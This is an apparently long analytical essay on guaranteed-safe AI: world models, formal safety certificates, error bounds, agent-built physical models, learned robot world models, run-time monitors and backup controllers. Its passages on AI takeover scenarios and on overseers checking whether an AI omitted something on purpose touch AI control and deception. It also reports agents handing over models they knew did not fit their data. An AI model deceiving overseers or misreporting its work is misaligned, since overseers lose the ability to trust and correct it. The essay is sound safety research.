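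This reply works by giving up a harder goal. The DNA example in the position paper, which Omohundro also co-wrote, calls for a model of how molecular structure relates to disease and an AI system that can verify that a sequence's risk is below a set bound. A list of permitted sequences would be safer in the short run, but it would block any new sequence until the board had assessed it. If much of an advanced AI system's value lies in proposing things that nobody has assessed, restricting it to a list gives up much of that value.

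### Can a model allow for what it doesn't know?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to doubts about accuracy by saying that a model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. This is sound, and developers who follow it will claim less than those who ignore it. But someone has to estimate the uncertainty. When seven expert teams analysed the same ammonia store, their estimates for accidents that they all knew to consider differed by factors of up to thousands, and no one can make an estimate for a danger that no one has thought of.

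Ammann answers more specifically that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the real temperature is 20 or 49. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. It needs less data about the starting state because it has to hold for a range of them. The 5.8 bar limit on the benzene column is a bound of this kind, and it shows that Dickson's demand for detailed starting data doesn't apply to every guarantee.

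However, a loose model can make safe actions look dangerous. If a column's limit is 1.5 bar, a proof that its pressure stays below 5.8 bar is useless. Seshia and colleagues wrote that overapproximate models work well for verifying device drivers, but that for self-driving cars in traffic they would probably produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless. If other cars may do anything physically possible, one of them could always swerve into yours, so the only provably safe plan is not to drive. Seshia later co-authored the position paper, so critics are not the only people who have seen this problem.

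Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, and Ammann reports that this was good enough for the robot to beat most people. A crude model can therefore support skilled behaviour. But a misjudged shot only loses the robot a point, and Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

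Overapproximation is most needed for modelling human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest that the model should instead give a set of actions each person might take, and that the verifier should check that the system is safe for all of them, so that nobody has to predict which one a person will choose.

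Assuming that people might do anything works well when physical limits contain the consequences. If a relief valve is large enough for every combination of open and closed valves, the vessel is safe from overpressure whatever the operators do with those valves. The assumption works less well when people's choices determine the harm. Suppose a patient can tolerate 40 milligrams of a drug, and a hospital's AI system orders 15. If the model says that a nurse may give the dose once, twice by mistake, or not at all, the worst case is 30 milligrams and the order passes. If the nurse may do anything, the worst case is the whole bottle, and the verifier will reject every order. Someone has to rule out a third dose, which would bring the total to 45 milligrams, using evidence from studying nurses or from a locked cabinet that releases only two doses.

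Ammann accepts much of this. He describes the approach as best suited to fields that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless their actions average out across a large group. Ammann doesn't consider it a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. These are large concessions, since conversation is one of the main uses of AI. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to wide coverage, and that securing software and infrastructure would be valuable in its own right.

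In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. This is a fair criticism of some of the advocacy. A verified power grid would be harder for an AI system to attack, but the proof would not make the AI system itself safe. Hatfield-Dodds also calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce sound approximations tight enough to be useful, and asks for a demonstration instead of more papers. Taken literally, the "risible" charge goes too far, because the relief valve and the column's temperature limit are useful sound bounds. Vancomycert, the certified controller for antibiotic doses, is a demonstration for one drug and a simple model of the body. Nobody has yet demonstrated a useful sound bound for an AI system that deals freely with the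 public.

### Do other safety methods assume just as much?

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. Testing relies on later conditions resembling those of the test, and threat modelling relies on the analysts having thought of the important threats. With a world model, the assumptions are at least written down. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

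This answers anyone who rejects certificates just because they involve assumptions. But methods differ in how much they assume and in what happens when an assumption fails. A certificate that relies on a thousand facts about the world can fail if any one of them is wrong, while a relief valve relies on only a few. Society also accepts many safeguards that offer no guarantee. An automatic trip that occasionally fails is still worth having, though relying on it alone against an intelligent adversary would be unwise.

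Writing the assumptions down helps because outsiders can then challenge them, as they might have challenged the wall thickness in the Michigan pipeline calculation. But developers can write down only the assumptions they know they are making. The makers of the Three Mile Island simulator could have listed everything in it without noticing what was missing.

Seshia and colleagues suggested choosing assumptions that the system can check while it runs. A car could assume that nearby vehicles will stay below a certain speed, measure their speeds continuously, and react if one exceeds it. Ammann, like Dalrymple and colleagues, wants a run-time monitor that hands control to a backup system when observations contradict the model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. That seems too strong, because a guarantee that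 depends on a condition is more useful if someone checks the condition. But needing a monitor does confirm that the proof can't provide safety by itself. Monitoring is also easier in a plant, where a thermometer can check many of the assumptions, than in a setting where the important assumption is that a user is telling the truth.

### If an AI can predict the world, can its overseers?

Dalrymple and colleagues' most ambitious reply starts from scenarios in which an AI system takes control from people. In many of these, the system carries out complicated plans very reliably, which would require it to predict the effects of its actions. They argue that if AI systems can become that dangerous, the world must be predictable enough for people to build sufficiently accurate models of it.

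This argument is partly right. It is inconsistent to believe both that the world is too chaotic for any model and that an AI system could plan a takeover years in advance. But an agent can succeed reliably without predicting accurately. Model predictive control (MPC), for example, can reach its target with a wrong model by measuring and correcting. An AI system could likewise try something, see how people responded and adjust. Its overseers, however, would need to know in advance whether any of those attempts would cause serious harm.

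The overseers also have to predict more than an AI system that wanted to cause harm would. The system could choose a plan whose steps it could predict and ignore everything else. A certificate has to cover every plan that the verifier might approve, including those whose effects are hard to predict.

Even when an AI system does have an accurate model, people need to get it out in a form they can check. A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, shows that this is possible in principle. They consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to n steps in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. They prove that anyone who can see how the agent would act on enough different goals can estimate P with an error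 of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met and observe which it pursues. In a simplified example, to learn how often a valve sticks, we could offer one goal that is met if the valve sticks at most 30 times in 100 attempts and another that is met if it sticks more often. A competent agent will pick the goal that is more likely to be met. We can then change the number 30 until the agent switches goals, which shows roughly how often the valve sticks.

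The estimate is much better for common events than for rare ones, which are largely what safety certificates are about. For an agent with a δ of 0.1 that can handle goals of 101 steps, the error is at most about 7 percentage points when an event has a probability of one half. When the probability is one in a million, the error could be as much as 150 in a million, so the extracted model might put the chance at zero or at 150 times its true value. Richens and colleagues note that such agents needn't learn about some low-probability events at all.

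The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Drift violates the assumption of fixed rules, and an explosion violates the last assumption because nothing the agent does afterwards will bring the plant back. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part. Even a perfectly extracted world model would be a vast table of probabilities, and people would still have to decide which of its states count as harm.

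A system can also predict well without having learned what people would recognise as the right model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned Newton's law, the researchers then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fit them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The network seems to have learned shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits.

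The experiment shows that we can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether a system has a coherent model. An inspector who extracted this network's law of gravity would have had good reason to reject it. But this was a specialised network trained only on positions, and many current AI systems can write down Newton's law when asked, so the experiment doesn't show that advanced AI lacks coherent models. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey that cites 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish that a world model is safe to use. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that learned models can predict plausible observations, but these predictions may not be precise enough for safe decisions, so developers still need structured knowledge of the physical and social environment.

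An AI system's ability to predict is therefore some evidence that a good model is possible, but the overseers still don't have one. They could ask the system to write its knowledge down as equations, then test the equations against data, as engineers would test a contractor's model of the column. If no one else could write the model, they would also have to consider whether the system had left something out on purpose.

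## Can AI build better or cheaper world models?

AI agents can already write small models of physical systems in minutes and for a few dollars, which removes part of the reason plant models fell out of date. But some of these models run without reporting errors and still give wrong answers, and checking them still requires access to a real plant, hospital or road. Neural networks that learn to imitate the world from video can rank robot control programs quite well, but they can't yet show that a serious accident is rare.

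### Which costs does AI reduce?

Much of the evidence from process plants dates from a time when few people could build or repair a model, which is partly why companies let models lapse. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and revise their own work, can now do some of that work. How much this helps depends on which part of the work was expensive.

| Part of the work | What AI agents can do | What still depends on the real system |
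|---|---|---|
| Writing equations and code | Draft, run and debug a model | Finding out what equipment is really there |
| Collecting data | Search logs and documents | Instruments, samples and what operators know |
| Testing the real system | Plan tests and analyse the results | Permission to disturb it, and time for it to respond |
| Validation | Run many checks and write rival models | New measurements, especially in unusual conditions |

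Suppose the $100,000 recalibration in the earlier example consists of $40,000 for writing and fitting the model, $15,000 for collecting data, $30,000 for plant tests and $15,000 for validation. If AI cuts the modelling cost by 90 per cent and halves the cost of data and validation, the total falls to $49,000, and the best interval between recalibrations falls from a year to a little over eight months. That is a worthwhile gain, but plant tests still cost $30,000, now 61 per cent of the total, because AI can't make a distillation column settle faster after each move.

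Some of the data is also in people's heads. *FacProcessTwin* (2026) describes a system that reads a plant's documents, questions an operator, and links the resulting model to live machine data. The system needs the operator because plant documents are rarely complete and are sometimes wrong, as they were at the Milford Haven refinery.

Agents can run experiments on a simulator instead of the plant. This makes sense because experiments on physical hardware are slow to set up and run (*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, 2026). But experiments on a simulator can't reveal where it differs from the plant.

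### What agents have built so far

In *Context is all you need*, Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Chemasim, the chemical company BASF's in-house simulator, which has very little public documentation. They gave language models the manual and some commented examples. Older models made many syntax errors, but recent ones mostly wrote valid input at the first attempt. One agent planned a separation process, and another built it in Chemasim, ran it and fixed the errors. For example, the two agents designed a two-column process to separate n-propanol from benzene, and the simulation agreed well with the planning agent's estimates.

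The agents did worse on harder mixtures. The researchers had hidden the names of the substances so the agents couldn't recall a published design. For water and pyridine, the agents never proposed a workable two-column process that uses toluene. When the researchers ruled out the agents' first choice, they produced a design that wouldn't work. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations* (2026), an agent connected to a commercial simulator also oversimplified problems and made calculation errors, so it still needed expert oversight.

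Other researchers have measured success rates on larger sets of tasks. *CRAFTS* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used seven cooperating agents to turn written requests into chemical process models. *Text-to-flowsheet* (Laub, Bosetti and Bardow, 2026) used a language model to convert encyclopedia descriptions of processes into simulations. Two studies used Modelica, a language in which engineers write physical models as equations. *Beyond Executable Models* (Wang, 2026) used agents to write, repair and tune such models, while *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) tested whether agents could produce calibrated models from descriptions and measurements of devices. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) tested whether AI could build factory models that track events such as a part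 arriving or a machine breaking down.

| Study | Result | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lin and colleagues | 75 of 82 models ran to completion, but their structure matched the reference only about 80 per cent | Existing simulation models |
| Laub and colleagues | For most of 30 processes, the flowsheet was as close to the experts' drawings as those were to each other | 101 drawings by 50 experts |
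| Wang | Agents passed 185 to 202 of 232 tasks, depending on the software around the language model | Tests in a simulator |
| Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira | The main agent built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts | The researchers' own models |
| Frochte and Schmidt, simulated devices | The nine better language models succeeded in 80 of 138 attempts | Simulated measurements with added noise |
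| Frochte and Schmidt, real magnet | 14 of 35 attempts met every requirement | Laboratory measurements |

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira cite an expert panel that in 2025 expected AI to need one or two decades before it could build a model and run the experiments to answer a question. A year later, their agent did this for small factory problems, typically in about two minutes and at $1.14 per valid model. Several of the studies used small or older language models, so newer ones would probably do better.

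But only the magnet test involved measurements of a real device, and none of the studies compared a model with a working process plant. *ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) reports the most ambitious design. Agents turned a written task into a preliminary package for an ammonia plant, including simulations, piping diagrams, a hazard study and relief calculations, for $224 in computing charges. No independent engineer has reviewed the package, and nobody has built the plant.

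### Models that run but are wrong

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira examined 243 attempts, of which 36 failed. Six ran out of their computing allowance, and the other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers. In 15 of these models, the agent had stopped two machines for an operator's break but had not stopped the operator, so the break was counted as work. Two others treated minutes as hours, so the predicted output was 60 times too low.

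A basic check that each model ran without failing caught none of these errors. The researchers then wrote eight more checks, such as whether every part that enters the factory also leaves it or remains inside. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and 21 of the 207 valid ones. They missed models that were consistent but answered a different question from the one in the task. Schweidtmann planted faults in the ammonia design, and the automated checks there also found only the faults their rules covered.

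One of Frochte and Schmidt's agents made a more worrying error when it modelled a battery-driven electric motor. The model's predictions matched the measured current and speed almost to within the sensor noise, even in five experiments the agent had never seen. In this kind of motor, the constant relating speed to voltage must equal the one relating current to torque, but the agent fitted them separately, as 0.614 and 1.158. So over 20 seconds, the modelled motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

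Checking that energy in equals energy out exposes this error immediately. More measurements of current and speed couldn't have revealed it, because the model's other electrical values were wrong by just enough to cancel the error out. Of 68 such models, only this one created energy, but a certificate based on it could be badly wrong about anything that depended on energy.

The most common failure, in 39 of the 58 failed attempts on the simulated devices, was a model that didn't fit even the data the agent had used to calibrate it. The agents delivered these models even though they knew the noise level and had calculated the models' errors, and in more than half of these cases they mentioned a problem in the report. Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three of the worst combinations of task and language model with an explicit limit on the acceptable error. The agents succeeded in 13 of 24 attempts,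 compared with none of nine without the limit. Whoever commissions a world model should therefore state how accurate it has to be.

The AI's work may also be correct while the simulator's physical data are wrong. Laub and colleagues' software correctly converted a description of how to make aniline from phenol, but the simulated product contained a lot of phenol. The simulator's data on how the two substances boil together left out a mixture that distillation can't separate at that pressure. An engineer checking a distillation column model has to look for the same kind of error.

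Cheap modelling does make it more affordable to build a second model independently, which is a valuable check on the first. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent rebuild a published model of a welding workshop. The agent's models disagreed with the published one, and the researchers traced the difference to an error by the human experts who built the original. After the researchers corrected the error, the models agreed to within 1 per cent.

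However, models from different AI systems may be less independent than they seem. One factory task stated that demand had doubled and supplied a model that already included the doubling. Agents using two language models attempted the task nine times and doubled demand again every time. In Frochte and Schmidt's study, eight attempts with language models from four companies gave nearly the same wrong mass for a sled, and two of them agreed to four significant figures. The agents had all made the same error when reconstructing the applied force from its samples. A regulator who saw eight models agree might wrongly treat them as eight independent confirmations.

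### Physical, learned and hybrid models

A purely learned model of the benzene column would replace the balance equations with a neural network or another flexible formula fitted to data. A hybrid model might keep the balances and learn only the tray efficiency.

Physical models take more work to build than learned models but need less data, because laws such as conservation of mass are built in. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) notes that physical models may also work outside the conditions used to fit them. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) explains that, without strong assumptions, a learned model is valid only where it has plenty of training data. It may therefore be unreliable even between the extremes of its data, for example at three-quarters load if a column has only ever run at half load and full load. According to *Machine Learning for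 Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023), hybrid models need less data than purely learned ones and extrapolate better.

A test on a simulated polymerisation supports this. *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (2026) trained three models on limited data from early in the reaction, then compared their later predictions with a full physical model. A neural network that predicted each time step from the previous one was unreliable beyond the training period. A network that learned the rates of change gave a smoother curve but overpredicted conversion. The hybrid model, which kept the known balances and learned only the missing part of the chemistry, continued to follow the physical model.

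Frochte and Schmidt tested extrapolation by raising one property of the device, such as a mass or an electrical resistance, by 50% and making the same change in the agents' physical models. For a spring and a motor, all 39 models that had passed the original test also passed the new one. The same change can't be made directly in learned models, because none of their parameters represents a property such as mass. The unchanged learned models had errors at least a hundred times the noise.

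But physical equations didn't guarantee good extrapolation. For the sled, the data left the law of friction uncertain, and only 6 of 19 physical models passed after the change. When the researchers tripled the force on the original sled, the physical models' errors ranged from about the noise level to about 1,000 times that, and the worst model was about as bad as the learned ones. For the spring, which responds in proportion to the force, a simple learned model handled three times the force well. Extrapolation worked when the equations had the right form and the data had settled the parameters that mattered.

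Hybrid models can still mislead an optimiser, as the vinyl acetate study showed. But companies turn to learned models partly because physical ones are expensive to write, so physical models should become more attractive as agents make them cheaper. Using physical models would also help with certification, because their equations are easier to inspect than learned models.

### Learned world models as test environments

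Many settings where people want to use AI have no convenient set of equations. A robot that folds clothes has to deal with cloth, clutter and friction, which are hard to model by hand. Researchers therefore train neural networks to predict video of what will happen next, and use them to test the robot's policy, the program that turns camera images into movements.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) describe the basic method in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They train a neural network on recordings of robots to generate the next images from earlier images and the robot's actions. To test a policy, they give it a starting image. The policy chooses an action, the network generates the result, and the policy responds to the new image. Another AI model judges from the finished video whether the robot succeeded. They repeat this many times and count the successes. These tests ranked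 different policies in the right order. The network imitated arm movements well but had trouble showing what happens when the robot touches objects.

Some later systems match real trials closely. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies that already had scores on a leaderboard of real-robot trials. Its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard's, and the generated trials took only 100 hours of computing on an advanced type of graphics chip. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores on four tasks also correlated strongly with real performance, though they were slightly too high. That test used starting positions from the conditions the network was trained on, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in unfamiliar ones. In a small comparison in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), with five real trials for each policy and task, two world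 models also made tasks look too easy.

Many other comparisons use a conventional simulator as the standard, so they don't show how well the network matches reality. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a new world model ranked eight policies exactly as the simulator did, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points in the success rate. A comparison model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. World models trained mainly on successful attempts can instead be too optimistic when a policy makes a mistake, and two of the models tested in *GroundedDream* (2026) overrated weak policies in particular. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model sometimes showed a finished task after the robot had failed to grasp the object.

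A world model can also get a policy's success rate roughly right while misrepresenting how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduced how policies fail. On one set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models misjudged the frequency of planning and execution failures by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Even the model that tracked success rates best poorly reproduced the stage of the task at which different policies failed.

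Zhang, Tang and colleagues also looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy start to fail. In 95 per cent of the tests on these tasks, the world models understated how much the success rate changed. This matters more for safety than the average score does, because a certificate has to specify the conditions under which the system is safe.

Developers of self-driving cars use similar methods. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists policy evaluation among the uses of GAIA-3, a driving world model. Another system, OmniDreams, generates only what the car's sensors would detect, while a conventional simulator handles the traffic and physics. Published comparisons between simulated scores and real driving seem scarcer than those for robots. The survey also warns that a world model tuned on familiar policies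 may misrank a new policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the model.

### Why a good ranking can't bound the risk

Researchers usually judge these world models by how well they rank policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), for example, treats the correlation between predicted and real success rates as a key measure, though it also lists the pattern of risks as something a world model should preserve. A good ranking helps a developer who has 20 policies and time to try only three on a real robot, but it doesn't show whether the top-ranked policy is safe.

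Suppose three policies fail in 2, 4 and 8 per cent of real trials, and a world model predicts failure rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. The predicted ranking is correct, and the correlation between predicted and real failure rates is 1. But if the safety specification allows failure in at most 1 per cent of trials, all three policies would pass in the world model despite failing too often in reality.

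The errors are also far too large for estimating the chance of rare events. An average error of 2.8 percentage points is small for a policy that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but it is 28,000 times the limit if certification requires showing that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million.

Running more generated trials doesn't solve this. Millions of trials without a failure would show only that failures are rare in the world model. They couldn't test for a kind of failure that the network had never learned to generate. If a failure occurs once in a million real trials and the training data contain 100,000 trials, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the data include an example. A controller trained on the same data could be unprepared for the same events that the world model leaves out.

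Learned world models can still help find dangers, though developers learn much less when a model shows no accidents. If one shows a robot knocking over a pan, for example, they can try to reproduce the accident safely on real equipment.

### ARIA's bet on AI-written models

The success of ARIA's programme depends on whether AI agents can write formal models and proofs on a very large scale while people remain able to audit them. Ammann wants a common mathematical language that can describe software, physical processes and neural networks in one model, and can also represent uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Ammann compares this language to the relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL, except that AI agents would be the heaviest users. Agents would work on many parts of a model in parallel, and a database would record every change and accept a theorem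 only with a valid proof.

Ammann gives several tests of success. The programme should produce convincing demonstrations on systems that matter, and a toolkit others can use, by the time it ends in late 2027. Mature applications should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A small human team should be able to direct and audit a much larger group of agents. Ammann also wants to move from toy examples to verified systems that survive changes and attacks in real use.

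The experiments with agents make the first half of this bet look quite likely to succeed, but they give less support to the second half, because people have to find the errors that automated checks miss. For example, a proof checker would accept a valid proof about a motor that creates energy unless someone had required the model to conserve energy. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI systems are, and plans to keep checking whether alignment methods still work as the systems become more capable.

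A convincing demonstration for a physical system would be a model, written by agents and audited by people, that accurately predicts new measurements after the equipment has aged or changed. The programme has about a year left, which is long enough to observe a condenser fouling but perhaps not a catalyst wearing out. A rare accident may not happen at all in that time.

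## Can a safety certificate allow for errors in its model?

A safety certificate can allow for errors in its model if someone can show how often the errors happen or how large they get. That evidence has to come from the real system, and the amount needed grows quickly when accidents are rare or the certificate covers a long period. A certificate can also cover a backup controller that takes over when the model is wrong, but this works only if the error is detected in time and a safe fallback exists.

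### How quickly small errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound in a footnote. Suppose a verifier has proved that a system is safe for n steps according to the model, and at each step the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. Then the probability that the system is really safe for all n steps is at least

(1 − ε)^n

With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.001, this is only 37 per cent. With an ε of 0.00001, it is 99 per cent.

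The formula assumes that ε holds at each step whatever happened earlier. If ε is only an average over all the steps, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε, which is still 99 per cent in the second case but zero in the first. The formula is pessimistic in counting every model error as an accident.

Somebody has to measure ε. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. So after N trials without an error, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, and showing that it is at most 0.00001 takes about 300,000. If one error turned up, the bound would rise to about 4.7/N, and showing that ε is at most 0.00001 would take about 470,000 trials.

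More generally, a developer who wants 99 per cent assurance needs about 300 times as many error-free trial steps as the certificate will cover. For one-in-a-million assurance, the multiple is 3 million. The benzene column's imaginary certificate put the chance of overpressure in the next 24 hours at one in a million, and supporting it would take 3 million days of error-free trials, or more than 8,000 years. Running 10,000 copies of an AI system at once would produce that many days of trials in ten months, but the days would not be independent if every copy ran into the same market crash.

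The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the calculation above, we can have about 63 per cent confidence in that conclusion, and 95 per cent would take 3 million miles without an intervention. Neither figure holds if other drivers start to behave differently, and the developer then has to start counting again.

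### Proving safety for a range of behaviour

No model of a physical system is exactly right at any step, so the developer must decide how large an error the proof should allow for. If the model is an overapproximation, meaning that it predicts a range of possible behaviours, the developer needs evidence only that the real behaviour stays within that range.

Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres and the level is now 1 metre. A model predicts that the level will rise by 2 metres an hour while the inlet valve is open. We want to certify how long a controller may leave the valve open. If the tank might fill up to a fraction w faster than predicted, the level after t hours is at most 1 + 2(1 + w)t metres, so the longest safe time is 2/(1 + w) hours. The last column of the table shows what happens if the tank fills 15 per cent faster than predicted.

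| Margin w | Longest permitted filling time | Final level if the model is right | Final level if the tank fills 15 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 h | 5.00 m | 5.60 m (overflows) |
| 10 per cent | 1 h 49 min | 4.64 m | 5.18 m (overflows) |
| 25 per cent | 1 h 36 min | 4.20 m | 4.68 m |
| 50 per cent | 1 h 20 min | 3.67 m | 4.07 m |
| 100 per cent | 1 h | 3.00 m | 3.30 m |

A margin of 25 per cent is enough here, but nobody would know that in advance. An owner who chose 50 per cent to be safe would leave a third of the available space empty whenever the model was right.

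The controller can recover some of that space by reading the level gauge while the tank fills. Suppose the gauge reads 3.3 metres after an hour. With the 50 per cent margin, the level can rise by at most 3 metres an hour, so the remaining 1.7 metres will take at least 34 minutes to fill. The valve can stay open for 14 minutes longer than the original limit, and the level ends at 4.6 metres instead of 4.07. But the proof now depends on the gauge being accurate. If it read 0.6 metres low, the same rule would let the tank overflow.

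None of the margins in the table would be enough if someone left a second inlet open and the tank filled at three times the predicted rate.

### Measuring the gap between model and reality

Developers can measure how far the real system departs from the model instead of guessing the margin. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames did this with a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and with a four-legged walking robot. For both, they used the same crude model, a point that moves forward and turns exactly as commanded.

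The researchers sent each robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and measured how far its position and heading after one step differed from the prediction. The largest of the wheeled robot's 600 errors was 0.198, in a measure that combines position and heading. By the 3/N rule, at least 99.5 per cent of errors drawn in the same way should be no larger, with 95 per cent confidence. For the walking robot they took 100 measurements, so the same rule gives at least 97 per cent.

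Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance, up to the measured size, to every step of the model. They adjusted the controllers until simulated tests supported at least a 99 per cent chance of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle. Without further tuning, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 hardware runs and the walking robot in all ten.

This is encouraging, but the hardware runs alone are weak evidence of reliability. With 95 per cent confidence, 40 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent, and ten successes that it is below about 26 per cent. The measured gap doesn't give a strong guarantee for a whole run either. The simulated runs lasted up to 200 steps, and if each step independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying within the gap, the chance that all 200 do is about 37 per cent. The robots probably did much better than that because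 a single large error rarely causes a crash, and the controller can correct it at the next step.

The test disturbances were also random, whereas an overapproximation has to cover the worst case. Over 100 steps, random pushes of equal size typically add up to about ten pushes, because many of them cancel. But a worn wheel might push a robot the same way at every step, which would add up to 100 pushes. Akella and colleagues also measured the errors under random commands, but in use the controller chose the commands. If it had favoured commands for which the model was inaccurate, as an optimiser can, the 99.5 per cent figure would not have applied.

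Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, set the margins more flexibly. They keep the original model, even if it is wrong, and add uncertainty to its starting state, inputs and measurements. A program then finds the smallest ranges of uncertainty that let the model reproduce every measured path. In one simulated test, the pendulum was 5 per cent longer than in the model. With 500 measured paths, they could guarantee, at a confidence above 99.9999 per cent, that the widened model would cover a new path with at least 95 per cent probability. Raising that probability to 98 per cent took about 1,160 paths.

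Fitting more ranges requires more data. With d ranges and N measured paths, the expected coverage is at least 1 − d/(N + 1). The stricter guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence, reduces to the 3/N rule when there is only one range. The pendulum had five ranges, which at 95 per cent confidence require about three times as many paths as one range. A more detailed description of the uncertainty can therefore avoid wasteful margins, but it takes more data to justify.

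Lützow and colleagues also used recordings of a real industrial robot arm. From 200 recorded movements, they could guarantee average coverage of about 97 per cent, and the widened model covered about 98 per cent of new movements. Each movement lasted only half a second, though. An hour contains 7,200 half-seconds, so 98 per cent coverage of each would guarantee practically nothing about the whole hour. In longer predictions, the calculated error bounds for some versions of the robot model also grew without limit after several steps, because friction changes abruptly when a joint is almost still.

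The safety specification determines what the widened model has to cover. A proof that a tank never overflows only requires the model's range to contain the real level at each moment. A rule that a valve must close within a minute of an alarm connects events at different times, so the model has to reproduce whole paths, which is a much stricter test. In the pendulum tests, Lützow and colleagues fitted some models only to contain each separate measurement. These models contained the measurements in 99 per cent of new cases but reproduced none of the new paths.

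Even a careful estimate of a model's error can leave out something important. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap studied a wheeled robot whose controller allowed for the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator. The first estimate of that gap ignored the simulator's randomness, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. After they re-estimated the gap from repeated random trials and redesigned the controller, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point.

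Sangeerth and colleagues' formal guarantee, of about 96 per cent, is weaker than those results suggest, because it applies to the robot's average path. The average path would run safely down the middle of a corridor if half the runs hit the left wall and half hit the right. They also compared the model only with a simulator, which they assume closely matches reality, and they leave measurements on real equipment to future work.

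All these guarantees require test data from the conditions in which the system will operate. Lützow and colleagues state that theirs don't hold once operating conditions change, so drift can invalidate a measured margin just as it invalidates a fitted parameter.

### Monitors and backup controllers

With a widened model, the run-time monitor has to check that the real system is still inside the range the proof allows for, and hand over to the backup controller if it isn't. Ammann wants ARIA's teams to certify the main controller, monitor and backup as one system, because the handover can fail even if each part works on its own.

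For the tank, the backup could close the inlet valve. Suppose the monitor reads the level every ten minutes, the valve takes another ten minutes to close, and the level can rise by at most 3 metres an hour. The level could rise by a metre before the valve was shut, so the backup has to take over by 4 metres. In general, the margin must be at least the fastest possible rise multiplied by the total delay. That fastest rise is also a modelling assumption. If a second inlet doubled it to 6 metres an hour, the tank could overflow even if the monitor and the backup both worked as designed.

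The backup therefore needs a model too, but that model can be much simpler. In the self-driving car example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the main system follows a full set of driving rules in specified situations. Outside those situations, a backup has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules, and its world model assumes less about the surroundings.

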